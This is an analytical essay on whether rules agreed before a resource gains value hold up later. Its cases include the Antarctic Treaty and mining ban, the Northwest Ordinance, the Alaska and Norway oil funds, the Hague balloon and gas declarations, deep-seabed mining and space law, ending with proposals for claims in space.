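In *Fifty years on*, the historian Peter Beck argues that governments mostly wanted to deny Antarctica to their rivals because of what might eventually happen there. He quotes John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office. Heap thought "fear of chaos" over the territorial claims was a main reason for the treaty. He believed the parties gained little from it but stood to lose a lot without it.

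The stakes in 1959 were therefore low only in the sense that no government was earning anything from Antarctica, so none had to give up income or dismantle a weapon. But the governments were worried about one another, which gave them the reason to negotiate that Elster found in most constitution-making. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), a study of the American meetings, suggests that the lack of urgency also helped officials speak more frankly.

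Even so, the US nearly chose a different course. In June 1957 the National Security Council (1957) adopted a plan to announce American claims after the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ended in December 1958. According to a State Department record from January 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed international control, which American scientists generally favoured. In March the Chiefs told the National Security Council that they wanted the Soviet Union to have no say in running Antarctica and the US to claim territory as soon as possible. Eisenhower overruled them and in May invited the other eleven governments, including the Soviet one, to negotiate a treaty. Beck notes that they signed it about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

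### What the treaty fixed

The Antarctic Treaty (1959) bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Observers from the leading parties can inspect any station at any time. Neither superpower would have allowed nearly as much access at home, but nobody had secrets to protect in Antarctica.

Under Article IV, signing the treaty doesn't weaken a territorial claim or imply that anyone recognises it. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim. If Chile builds a base, for example, that doesn't strengthen its legal case. This removed a reason to race for territory without deciding who owned it. In Fearon's model, states hold out for the better of two lasting deals, but Article IV didn't divide the territory, so these governments had no shares to bargain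 over.

Decisions under the treaty, including amendments, need the agreement of every consultative party, meaning the twelve founders and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica. After thirty years, any of them could ask for a conference to review the treaty. The conference could propose amendments by majority vote, and if an amendment hadn't taken effect two years later, a member could give two years' notice and leave.

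Many people mistook this review clause for an expiry date. Beck found this error in *The Times* and even in the writings of Paul Daniels, who had played a leading part in the negotiations. In 1991, the consultative parties issued a declaration celebrating the treaty, and nobody called a review.

### The argument over minerals

The Antarctic Treaty left out mining. Its members began to discuss the subject at their 1972 meeting, and the 1973 oil crisis made it more pressing. In *Memorandum NSCU/DM–39A*, addressed to President Nixon, Rush concluded that mining was a permitted peaceful use, but expected nothing in Antarctica, except possibly oil, to be worth extracting in the foreseeable future.

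The memorandum advised against going ahead alone, because other members would accuse the US of violating the treaty and might reassert their claims. A treaty that already served American interests was worth more than undiscovered minerals. The memorandum also advised against a temporary ban on mining, because it would probably become indefinite.

In June 1988 the members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it never took effect. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Australian prime minister Bob Hawke announced on 22 May 1989 that his country would not sign, and French prime minister Michel Rocard joined him that August. The convention could not work without the states that claimed territory, so Australia's refusal was enough to stop it.

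Hawke's timing was good. An Argentine supply ship had run aground and leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989, and the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil in Alaska in March. Oil prices had collapsed three years earlier, so companies had little reason to lobby for drilling in Antarctica. The members negotiated a ban in just under a year and adopted it in October 1991 as part of the Madrid Protocol, which came into force in January 1998.

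### What happens in 2048?

People now make the same mistake about the mining ban that they once made about the treaty, and say that it expires in 2048. In fact that is the year in which any consultative party may first ask for a review conference. *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* provides two ways to amend the ban:

| | At any time | Through a review conference, from 2048 |
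|---|---|---|
| To adopt a change | All consultative parties | A majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 |
| To bring it into force | Ratification by all consultative parties | Ratification by three-quarters of consultative parties, including all 26 from 1991 |

Each of the 26 will therefore keep its veto after 2048, but states that became consultative parties later will lose theirs. To lift the ban, a conference would also have to propose binding rules for deciding which mining was acceptable.

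The Protocol also has a withdrawal clause, which the US insisted on before it would sign. If a conference adopts a change that still isn't in force three years later, any member may leave on two years' notice. A state that wanted to mine could leave this way, but not before 2053, and only after persuading at least 20 of the original 26 to vote for a change.

In 2023 all the consultative parties reaffirmed the ban on Antarctic mining at a meeting in Helsinki and stated that it does not expire in 2048 or any other year. The American embassy in South Africa told the Daily Maverick (2024) that three-quarters of them had co-sponsored the resolution. The newspaper's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* argues that the ban is still vulnerable to pressure. The resolution isn't binding, and the ban exempts scientific research, which can look much like prospecting. Campaigners in Cape Town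 protested in January 2023 when the *Karpinsky*, a Russian ship that surveys the geology of the seabed, stopped there.

### Fishing as a harder test

Nobody has yet found a mineral deposit in Antarctica that would be profitable to mine, so the mining ban has cost the countries that agreed to it almost nothing. Governments have found it much harder to agree about krill, small crustaceans that fleets already catch profitably for fish feed and dietary supplements.

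A separate commission, which also works by consensus, manages fishing around Antarctica. It created a large reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016 and has not agreed on another since. In October 2026, its members ended their annual meeting in Hobart without agreeing on new reserves or revised fishing rules (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). Pressure to expand the catch was growing. Many members had pushed to protect the western Antarctic Peninsula (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026).

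The unanimity rule explains both outcomes, because any one government can block a repeal of the mining ban or the creation of a new reserve. It is now hard for the members to undo rules they agreed on before a resource became valuable, or to add rules they left out.

The Antarctic Treaty's members have made some progress on smaller matters that don't restrict fishing. They published the minutes of their 2026 meeting in record time after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pressed for more openness, as Walters reported in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026).

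### The Northwest Ordinance

On 13 July 1787, while the Constitutional Convention was meeting in Philadelphia, the old Congress in New York passed a law to govern the land between the Ohio River and the Great Lakes. According to *An Ordinance for the Government of the Territory of the United States* (2024), a history from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), committees had begun revising earlier plans for the region in 1786. Congress was nearly bankrupt and wanted to sell the land. A company of New England veterans wanted to buy some of it, but first they wanted to know how the government would govern it.

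Congress' *Ordinance of 1787* first placed the Northwest Territory under a temporary government of appointed officials. Once the territory had 5,000 free adult men, they could elect an assembly. The region would become three to five states, and each could join the Union on an equal footing with the original thirteen when it had 60,000 free inhabitants. Article 6 banned slavery. Congress described these promises as a compact that would "forever remain unalterable, unless by common consent".

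The ban on slavery had seemed unlikely to pass. In 1784 Thomas Jefferson proposed banning slavery after 1800 in all the western territories, and lost by a single vote. Nathan Dane of Massachusetts, who drafted much of the 1787 law, first left the ban out because he didn't expect the other states to accept it. He added it at the end when he saw that the mood was favourable, and it met no opposition. Southern delegates may have had a commercial reason to agree. William Grayson of Virginia wrote that they wanted to prevent competition from tobacco and indigo grown north of the Ohio.

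Congress organised the land south of the river in 1790, three years after the land to the north, under nearly the same rules but without the ban on slavery. The clearest difference between the two cases was that people in the south already had something to lose. Settlers there already held slaves, and North Carolina had handed over the land on the condition that Congress would do nothing to free them.

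### Attempts to bring slavery back

The stakes in the north rose as settlers arrived. In 1802 a convention in the Indiana Territory, which then included Illinois, asked Congress to suspend Article 6 for ten years. A committee under John Randolph, a Virginian slaveholder, refused, saying it would be dangerous to weaken a rule meant to promote the region's happiness and prosperity. Later committees were more sympathetic, but Congress never suspended the article.

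The territory's leaders then evaded the ban on slavery. An 1805 law let a master bring an enslaved person into Indiana and have him sign a contract of service, sometimes for longer than he could expect to live. If he refused, the master could take him back to a slave state. Indiana repealed the law in 1810, after settlers opposed to slavery had gained control of the assembly, and banned slavery in its 1816 constitution. Illinois, by then a separate territory, kept similar contracts. When it became a state in 1818, its constitution banned bringing in new slaves but left most existing servitude in place.

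The most serious attempt to reverse the ban came in Illinois. In 1822 Edward Coles, a Virginian who had freed the people he had inherited as slaves, won the governorship with about a third of the vote because his opponents split the rest. He asked the legislature to end the servitude that remained. Instead, the legislature called a referendum on holding a new constitutional convention, which everyone understood as a step towards legalising slavery. Supporters of the referendum got the two-thirds majority they needed by expelling one representative and giving his seat to a rival who would vote for it.

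On 2 August 1824, voters rejected the convention by 6,640 to 4,972. It would have gone ahead if about 835 of those who voted against it had voted for it.

Many of these voters had come from slave states, and plenty of them had no sympathy for Black people, whose rights Illinois restricted severely for decades. But small farmers did not want to compete with slave labour or live under the planters they had left behind. The ban had also led slaveholders who feared losing their slaves to settle in Kentucky or Missouri instead, so fewer of them were in Illinois to vote in 1824.

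Levinson and Sachs call this kind of entrenchment functional. It was doubtful whether Article 6 still bound Illinois after statehood, and the Supreme Court later held that the ordinance had lost its force when the states joined the Union. By then the ban had helped produce an electorate that would defend it.

It was much less effective at protecting the people it was meant to protect. The historian Paul Finkelman has stressed that the article at first did little for those already enslaved. The census counted 917 slaves in Illinois in 1820 and still counted 331 in 1840.

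### The promise to Native nations

*The Northwest Ordinance* quotes another article of the same law, which promised "the utmost good faith" towards the Indians. The article said that nobody would take their land without their consent or disturb their liberty, except in "just and lawful wars authorized by Congress".

The promise failed almost at once. Most of the land Congress was selling belonged to Native nations that had not agreed to give it up. War began in 1790, and the next year a confederacy of those nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. After the US won in 1794, its negotiators obtained most of what is now Ohio. Congress passed a law in 1830 to remove eastern nations west of the Mississippi. In 1838 militiamen marched about 850 Potawatomi out of Indiana at gunpoint, and more than 40 died on the way.

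Free farmers wanted the slavery ban for their own reasons, but they also wanted Native land, so each new wave of them strengthened the ban and weakened the promise of good faith. The exception made the promise easier to weaken, because it left Congress to judge which of its own wars were just. Neither enslaved people nor Native people could vote, so a difference in their voting rights can't explain why the two articles fared differently.

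The promise of equal statehood had the strongest defenders, the settlers and the new states. Some delegates in Philadelphia wanted the eastern states to keep permanent control over the west. But settlers could make the west ungovernable if Congress broke its word, and each new state gained votes in Congress that it could use to support the next. Ohio joined in 1803, and in 1848 Wisconsin became the fifth state formed from the Northwest Territory.

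### Alaska's lost windfall

Alaska learned to save its oil money after spending an early windfall. In September 1969 it sold the right to drill for oil at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC* records that some people suggested saving part or all of the money, but the state spent it within a few years on infrastructure and social programmes. These were probably useful in a young and poor state, but many Alaskans felt that the money had vanished. In April 1975 the legislator Terry Gardiner asked in a letter to newspapers what had happened to it, and Commonwealth North (2026) credits that question with building support for a permanent fund.

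The state's constitution did not allow the government to reserve revenue for particular purposes, so supporters had to amend it. The amendment required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income to go into the fund, and the state could invest the principal but not spend it. *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*, from the corporation that manages the fund, adds that the amendment also stopped legislators from spending the money without a public vote.

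Cole writes in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that the state Senate left oil taxes out of the plan. Two senators said this gutted it. One of them, John Huber, voted for it anyway because his constituents were angry that the state had "piddled away" the first windfall. Another senator, Jay Kerttula, believed people wanted to save everything "except for us". The Senate approved the plan 18 to 1, and about two-thirds of voters approved it in November 1976.

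Oil did not start flowing through the new pipeline until the following summer. The fund's first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000. People expected far more to come, but no school or road depended on that money yet.

### Why Alaskans fight over the dividend

The amendment protected the principal but let the legislature decide how to use the income. In 1980 Governor Jay Hammond signed a law, described in *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, that would pay part of the income directly to residents. Hammond wanted each of them to have a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund. The US Supreme Court struck down that law, which paid long-term residents more, and the state began paying equal dividends in 1982.

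Hammond's plan worked very well for a time. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 per cent said no.

Oil prices fell sharply after 2014, and Alaska, which has no state income tax or sales tax, soon had a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, leaving each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that dividends need an annual appropriation like other spending, whatever formula is in the law. Politicians have argued over the amount nearly every year since, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

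The constitution has protected the fund's principal throughout, but the ordinary law on dividends did not hold in the first severe budget crisis. Hammond had created powerful defenders, but many of them defended the dividend rather than the fund itself. Some politicians have campaigned for dividends so large that paying them would reduce the fund's future income.

### Norway's fund without a lock

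Norway found its first major oil field in 1969 and began production in 1971, but Parliament did not create the country's oil fund until 1990. In 1983, according to the Centre for Public Impact, an expert committee had proposed a fund from which the government could spend only the return after inflation. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history* gives several reasons for creating the fund, including protection against falling oil prices and the future cost of an ageing population.

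For six years the fund had no money because the government had no surplus to deposit. The government made the first transfer in May 1996. It was under two billion kroner, or about $305 million, according to The Local's *How did a nation of 5.3 million people end up*. By the end of 2025 the fund's investments alone had earned 13,457 billion kroner (Norwegian Petroleum, *Management of revenues*), thousands of times the first deposit.

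Norway's rule is formally much weaker than Alaska's. Parliament could change the law on the fund by a simple majority, and the limit on spending is a guideline that politicians adopted in 2001. Under this guideline, the government should spend no more over time than the fund's expected real return. Politicians first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017.

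The main political test came from the Progress Party, which had long argued for spending more oil money at home. It entered government in 2013 and took the finance ministry, yet it kept the guideline and was in office when the government tightened it. This was easier because the fund had multiplied many times over, so a government could keep to three per cent and still spend more each year. The guideline applies "over time", so governments can also exceed the limit in a crisis without abandoning it, as Norway did during the pandemic in 2020.

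Both places already knew about the oil and roughly who would collect the revenue, so they did not act behind a veil of ignorance. But they acted before people had come to depend on that revenue, and Alaska had already learned painfully what would happen if it didn't act.

### Do good institutions have to come first?

Norway already had honest courts, a capable civil service and a stable democracy when it found oil. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik tested whether such institutions determine if natural resources help or harm a country. In their model, entrepreneurs can either produce things or grab a share of the resource money. More resources draw talent out of production and make the country poorer if its institutions reward grabbing, but add to income if they reward production.

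They examined growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured dependence on resources by the share of primary exports in national income, and rated institutions from 0 to 1 on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and the risk that the government would seize property. They estimated that

effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × quality of institutions

For a country with a rating of 0.5, a resource share ten percentage points higher was associated with annual growth about 0.66 points lower. Over 25 years, that would leave the country about 15 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. With a rating of 1, the same increase was associated with growth about 0.1 points higher. The relationship turns positive above a rating of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries exceeded.

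This supports the idea that Norway's institutions mattered more than its fund, because they made the fund credible. It is weaker evidence that a country should build institutions early. The ratings date from the early 1980s, when many of the countries had already been exporting oil or minerals for decades, so resource money could have corrupted a country's government and lowered its rating. A companion paper, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), discusses this possibility and calls the result a double resource curse.

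*Constitutions and the resource curse* (2007) criticizes such ratings and instead uses the form of government, which resource money is less likely to have changed. Among democracies, it finds the curse in presidential systems but not in parliamentary ones. Formal rules may therefore matter too, although countries that chose parliamentary systems could differ in other ways that affect growth.

### Design and luck

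Writers pick these cases because they lasted, which limits what the cases can prove. But part of each one failed or nearly did, and comparing that part with the rest is more informative than the fact of survival.

Where the rules held, their defenders usually had little to do. Hawke only had to withhold his signature, and Congress only had to leave Indiana's petitions unanswered. Alaskans who wanted to keep the fund's principal had to act only if someone proposed an amendment. The drafters deserve credit for this because they required broad consent for any change. Norway, the exception, relied on parties that agreed with the rule and expected one another to keep it.

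Some rules also gave people a reason to defend them. Hammond planned the dividend to do this. The Antarctic Treaty gave votes to countries that do research there, and those countries have reason to protect a continent reserved for science. The slavery ban did this more effectively than either, but Dane seems to have added it because he saw a chance to pass it, without foreseeing who would vote in Illinois.

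How much governments gave up by keeping the rules depended partly on design. Alaska's constitution requires the state to save only a quarter of its royalties, and Norway lets each government spend a growing sum. In Antarctica, governments gave up little because of geology and the price of oil, which diplomats did not control. Antarctica has never attracted a company ready to mine, unlike the deep seabed, where governments rewrote the mining rules within a few years.

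Chance also decided who was in office at the critical moment and when negotiations took place. If Coles's opponents had united behind one candidate in 1822, Illinois would have had a governor who favoured the constitutional convention. If Hawke had signed in 1989, the convention allowing mining in Antarctica might have come into force. If the earlier negotiations over Antarctica had run six months longer, they would have ended in the middle of the U-2 crisis.

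The rules that lasted, unlike the US promise to Native nations, never had to restrain a party far stronger than everyone it had made promises to. In 1791 those nations could defeat an American army, but within a few decades they could no longer stop the US from taking their land, and nobody with the power to enforce the promise wanted to.

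## Which early agreements failed or were rewritten once the stakes rose?

Unlike the Antarctic mining ban, the bans on aerial bombing and poison gas shells that governments agreed to at The Hague in 1899 were soon severely tested. Within sixteen years armies wanted to use both weapons, and neither ban stopped them. Governments later set rules for the deep seabed and outer space, also before the stakes rose, and these have been loosened under pressure but not abandoned.

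### Balloons

Russia called the 1899 peace conference and proposed limits on many kinds of arms. Delegates refused to limit guns, explosives or military budgets, but they accepted a ban on dropping projectiles from balloons with almost no debate. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, attributes the easy acceptance of the ban to the weapon being useless. Balloons drifted with the wind. When Austria sent small balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849, the wind blew some of them back over the Austrian lines.

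Russia wanted the ban to be permanent. The American delegate, Captain Crozier, objected to outlawing forever a weapon that nobody had experience using. He argued that if airships became steerable, they might win battles and confine the destruction to places that mattered. He asked for a five-year limit and got it, although the Russian delegate held out for at least ten. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows that the ban ended on 4 September 1905 and that Britain never joined it.

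By then the stakes were visible. In 1902 and 1903 the French airship Lebaudy made flights of 60 miles at nearly 25 miles an hour, and in 1905 the French held bombing trials. When Belgium proposed renewing the ban at the second Hague conference in 1907, 30 governments supported it in committee, five opposed it and nine abstained, according to Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*. France and Russia were among the opponents. Germany agreed only on condition that every other government did, which was unlikely given that opposition.

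Twenty-seven of the 44 governments signed. Under the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), the new ban would last until the close of a third peace conference, any party could leave on a year's notice, and the ban would lapse in any war that a non-member joined. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify, and neither had much of an air force to give up. Britain had ignored the earlier ban because balloons were harmless then, but it wanted the new one because airships could now fly over its navy.

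The ban was first tested in 1911, when Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya. A member of parliament asked the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, whether the two sides were observing it. Grey replied that Italy had not signed the ban and the sultan had not ratified it (Hansard, 1911).

German airships first bombed England on 19 January 1915. By the end of the war, air raids had killed 1,413 people in Britain, according to official figures quoted in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015). The worst raid, on London in June 1917, killed 162, including 18 children at a school in Poplar. Germany didn't break the balloon ban with these raids, because its promise had expired and it had declined to make another.

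The third peace conference never met, so the 1907 ban has never expired. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the ban "is not binding and will not be observed", but the United States has never formally withdrawn. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) recommends that the United States withdraw now, because Ukraine has shown that cheap balloons can carry bombs and drones deep into Russia.

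Royse concluded that no power in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. That may be too strong as a general law, since the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but it fits the balloon ban closely. Governments signed the ban in 1899 based on what they thought of balloons, so their signatures were very weak evidence of what they would do with bombers.

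### Gas shells

The ban on gas had no expiry date. In the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, it bound Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary from 1900, and Britain from 1907. The United States never joined. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, thinks this ban, too, was easy to agree on because nobody yet had the weapon.

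Gas became worth having in the winter of 1914, when the armies in France were stuck in trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, later wrote that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches and that he needed something better. German gunners tried chemical shells in October 1914 and again in January 1915, both times with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied lines.

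Germany could therefore say that it had fired no projectiles. A British minister conceded in the Commons that the declaration covered only projectiles, but said that its purpose was obviously to stop the gas (Hansard (1915)). A semi-official article in a Cologne newspaper compared a drifting cloud to flooding a position with water, and argued that only gas shells would leave soldiers no chance of escape (*A German Defence*, Papers Past). The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) added that France had used gas first. These defences are in tension, because it would not matter who had used gas first if gas clouds were legal.

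The distinction between cylinders and shells did not last long. British troops released their own chlorine that September, and both sides later fired millions of gas shells, which they had promised not to do. The declaration also had the same exit clause as the balloon ban, so any binding force it still had ended when the United States, which was not a party to it, entered the war in April 1917. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, puts the war's gas casualties at about 1.29 million, of whom roughly 7 per cent died.

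Unlike the balloon ban, the gas ban still had influence after it was broken. Governments banned the use of gas again in 1925, and the main armies of the Second World War did not use it against each other in Europe. Price argues that the broken ban helped because it had singled gas out, so people went on treating any use of gas as a scandal, whereas their objections to bombing depended on whom the bombs hit. Mattox suspects that the great powers simply found gas more trouble than it was worth, since it depends on the wind and soldiers can protect themselves against it.

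Mattox's explanation accounts for the contrast with aerial bombing, which was extremely useful and which most of the great powers had refused to give up in 1907. But it doesn't explain why the United States didn't use gas against Japanese troops in caves, when an American general quoted by Price judged it the most promising weapon for that purpose. The early ban probably made a small difference, although it didn't protect soldiers at Ypres.

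### The seabed's "common heritage"

The seabed rules broke down more slowly, and without anyone breaking a promise. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly about manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal that lie loose on the deep ocean floor and also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo wanted an international agency to control them and thought it could be earning $5 billion a year by 1975, mostly for poor countries.

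On 17 December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the "common heritage of mankind". The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. The declaration barred any state from owning any part of the deep seabed and left the terms of mining to a later treaty. Countries could vote for the phrase while reading it differently. American officials could read it as allowing an agency that licensed companies and collected a modest royalty, while many developing countries read it as collective ownership, with an agency that would do the mining itself.

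Nobody was mining the nodules in 1970, but it was clear that only a few rich countries had the ships and engineers to do it. Each government therefore knew whether its country would be able to mine, even though it didn't know how much the nodules were worth.

Companies soon took the prospect of deep-sea mining seriously. In November 1974 an American firm, Deepsea Ventures, sent the US Secretary of State a claim to exclusive rights over 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The State Department declined to recognise it. In 1978 an international consortium lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from a depth of about five kilometres. In 1980 Congress passed a law to license American miners until a treaty acceptable to the United States came into force.

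Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant had to survey two sites of equal value and give one up. President Reagan refused to sign. Britain and West Germany didn't sign either, and most other industrial states signed but didn't ratify.

By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. It was due to enter into force a year later, with an Authority that had almost no members able to mine or to pay for it. The General Assembly adopted a new agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the deadline. In form it "implemented" Part XI, but it also said that it would prevail wherever the two conflicted, and they conflicted on most of what the industrial states had objected to:

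| | Part XI, 1982 | The 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must offer to sell theirs to the Enterprise | No such duty |
| Output | Limits to protect mines on land | No limits of this kind |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Fee before mining starts | $1 million a year | None |
| Blocking a decision | Industrial states could be outvoted on many questions | A majority of the main consumers, or of the main investors, can block |
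| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | Ordinary amendment rules |

Rising stakes only partly explain why the early bargain failed. The industrial states turned against its terms in the 1970s, when the stakes rose, but by 1994 the stakes had fallen again. Metal prices had been low for years, and nobody expected to mine the deep seabed soon. That made the rewriting easier, because developing countries were giving up a share of money that no longer seemed to be coming. Most industrial states then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

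The revised agreement kept the principle that no state may own the deep seabed, but dropped the terms that would have burdened the countries capable of mining it.

### Licences from Washington

Demand for battery metals, and worry about China's hold over them, has since revived the prospect of mining. TheМетals Company, a Canadian firm, had been exploring under contracts with the Authority sponsored by the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga. In June 2021 Nauru used a clause of the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline and had still not adopted the rules at the end of 2025, by which time about 40 governments wanted a pause or a ban on mining.

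On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licensing under the 1980 law. Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. In January 2026, NOAA adopted rules that let a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, instead of one after the other.

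The American government argues that it can't violate a convention it never joined, and that mining the seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. The Authority and many of its members, including China, reply that the ban on unilateral mining now binds every country. The US vote in 1970 helps their case a little, though General Assembly declarations are not treaties.

The members also have some practical leverage. The convention forbids them to recognise mining rights acquired outside it, so a company with an American permit may have trouble if it needs ships, smelters or customers in member countries. How much trouble depends on whether those countries want the metal. If an American company sells nodules at a profit and nobody refuses them, the members will find it hard to justify making their own companies wait.

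### The Moon before the landing

The Outer Space Treaty is the strongest candidate for a set of rules made behind a veil of ignorance. Governments signed it in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to get there, and neither could be sure which would arrive first, so each could see an advantage in barring the winner from claiming the Moon.

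Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". The treaty also bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and from building military bases on the Moon, and it requires them to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. More than 110 states are parties, including every major space power.

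After Americans landed on the Moon, Congress declared by law that the flag they had planted was not a claim of sovereignty. The United States kept its promise not to claim territory there, but it had no use for the territory. No other country accepted the claim that eight equatorial countries made in 1976 to the stretches of orbit above them, where communications satellites are most useful.

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is under more strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear device to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, and that April vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. No state is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

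The 1967 Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify whether a company that digs up lunar ice and sells it has appropriated part of the Moon or only used it, as Article I allows everyone to do. The question hardly mattered at the time, and leaving it unanswered may even have made agreement easier.

### Why so few states joined the Moon Agreement

In 1979, the United Nations tried to set rules for resources in space with the Moon Agreement, which covers the Moon and the rest of the solar system apart from the Earth. The agreement calls lunar resources the common heritage of mankind and says that nobody can own them while they are in place. It also has a trigger clause, a rule that takes effect only once a stated threshold is crossed. When mining "is about to become feasible", the parties must set up a regime to govern it and share the benefits fairly.

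Under the Moon Agreement, states had to accept that the Moon's resources were the "common heritage of mankind" before they knew what obligations would follow, and the text didn't define when those would be settled. They could see what the obligations might be, because negotiators were then writing the same phrase into Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, which covers seabed mining. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts, campaigned against ratification and hired a lobbyist who had been an American negotiator on the seabed. The Senate never voted on the agreement.

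No state that has launched people into space on its own has joined the Moon Agreement. Membership reached 18, then fell to 17 when Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. Saudi Arabia had signed the rival Artemis Accords in 2022.

### Reading mining into the treaty

National governments have been deciding for themselves whether resources extracted in space can be owned. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract, with a disclaimer that the country is not claiming sovereignty over anything. The 1980 US seabed law included the same permission and disclaimer for seabed minerals. Luxembourg passed a space resources law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

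In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The Accords say that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, where others should give notice and avoid interfering. By early 2026 about 60 states had signed, but not Russia or China, which are planning a lunar base together.

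The same year, NASA offered to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies that would collect it and leave it on the Moon. One firm bid a dollar. NASA wanted to set a precedent for private sales and didn't need the soil itself.

The American reading is reasonable. Since 1969, states have kept the samples they brought back from the Moon, and nobody has seriously disputed their ownership. But a few hundred kilograms of rock for laboratories is a weak precedent for industrial mining. The Moon's best ice probably lies in a limited number of dark craters near its poles. Without claiming the ground, a company could surround a deposit with a safety zone and mine it until nothing is left, which is most of what an owner could do.

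The 1967 ban on claiming territory is holding, though obeying it has required little sacrifice so far. Governments are openly reinterpreting the 1967 rules on resources, before there is much money to be made. Neither the ban nor the resource rules have been tested by a party that stood to gain a fortune by ignoring them.

### Rules for deep space before it has value

In *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance*, Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argue that states should agree on binding rules for space now, before it becomes clear who will have to clean up debris or which country or company will first profit from mining.

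*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also calls for early work on property claims in space. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote it, goes into more detail in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that seized much of the solar system could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Nearly everything else of value lies around other stars.

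He suggests that governments could ban large claims for a time or require international approval for them. They could also agree on limits that take effect only once an intelligence explosion starts or economic activity in space reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. Or someone could add a clause to any new space law or treaty that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, unless its purpose is scientific. He thinks an advocate could get such a clause in "without much pushback", because officials regard rapid expansion into space as vanishingly unlikely in the next few decades. He says all of these ideas need more research.

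He is probably right about the pushback. The balloon ban passed for the same reason, and in 1907 the governments that had learned what airships could do declined to renew it. When a clause passes because nobody cares about it, it also has nobody to defend it at first. The ban on claiming the Moon is more encouraging, since it also passed easily and has lasted almost sixty years, but it has not yet kept anyone from something they badly wanted.

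Countries can also predict who will benefit from space mining better than Ligor and Matthews suggest. SpaceX, an American company, has recently launched more than four-fifths of the mass reaching orbit. It could lose that lead, and nobody knows who will be ahead in 2060. But the United States has about as much reason to expect to win as it had with the seabed in 1970, and it could reject a rule requiring everyone's approval, as it rejected Part XI. Terms that let the leading country mine and require it to share only above a very high ceiling would have a better chance.

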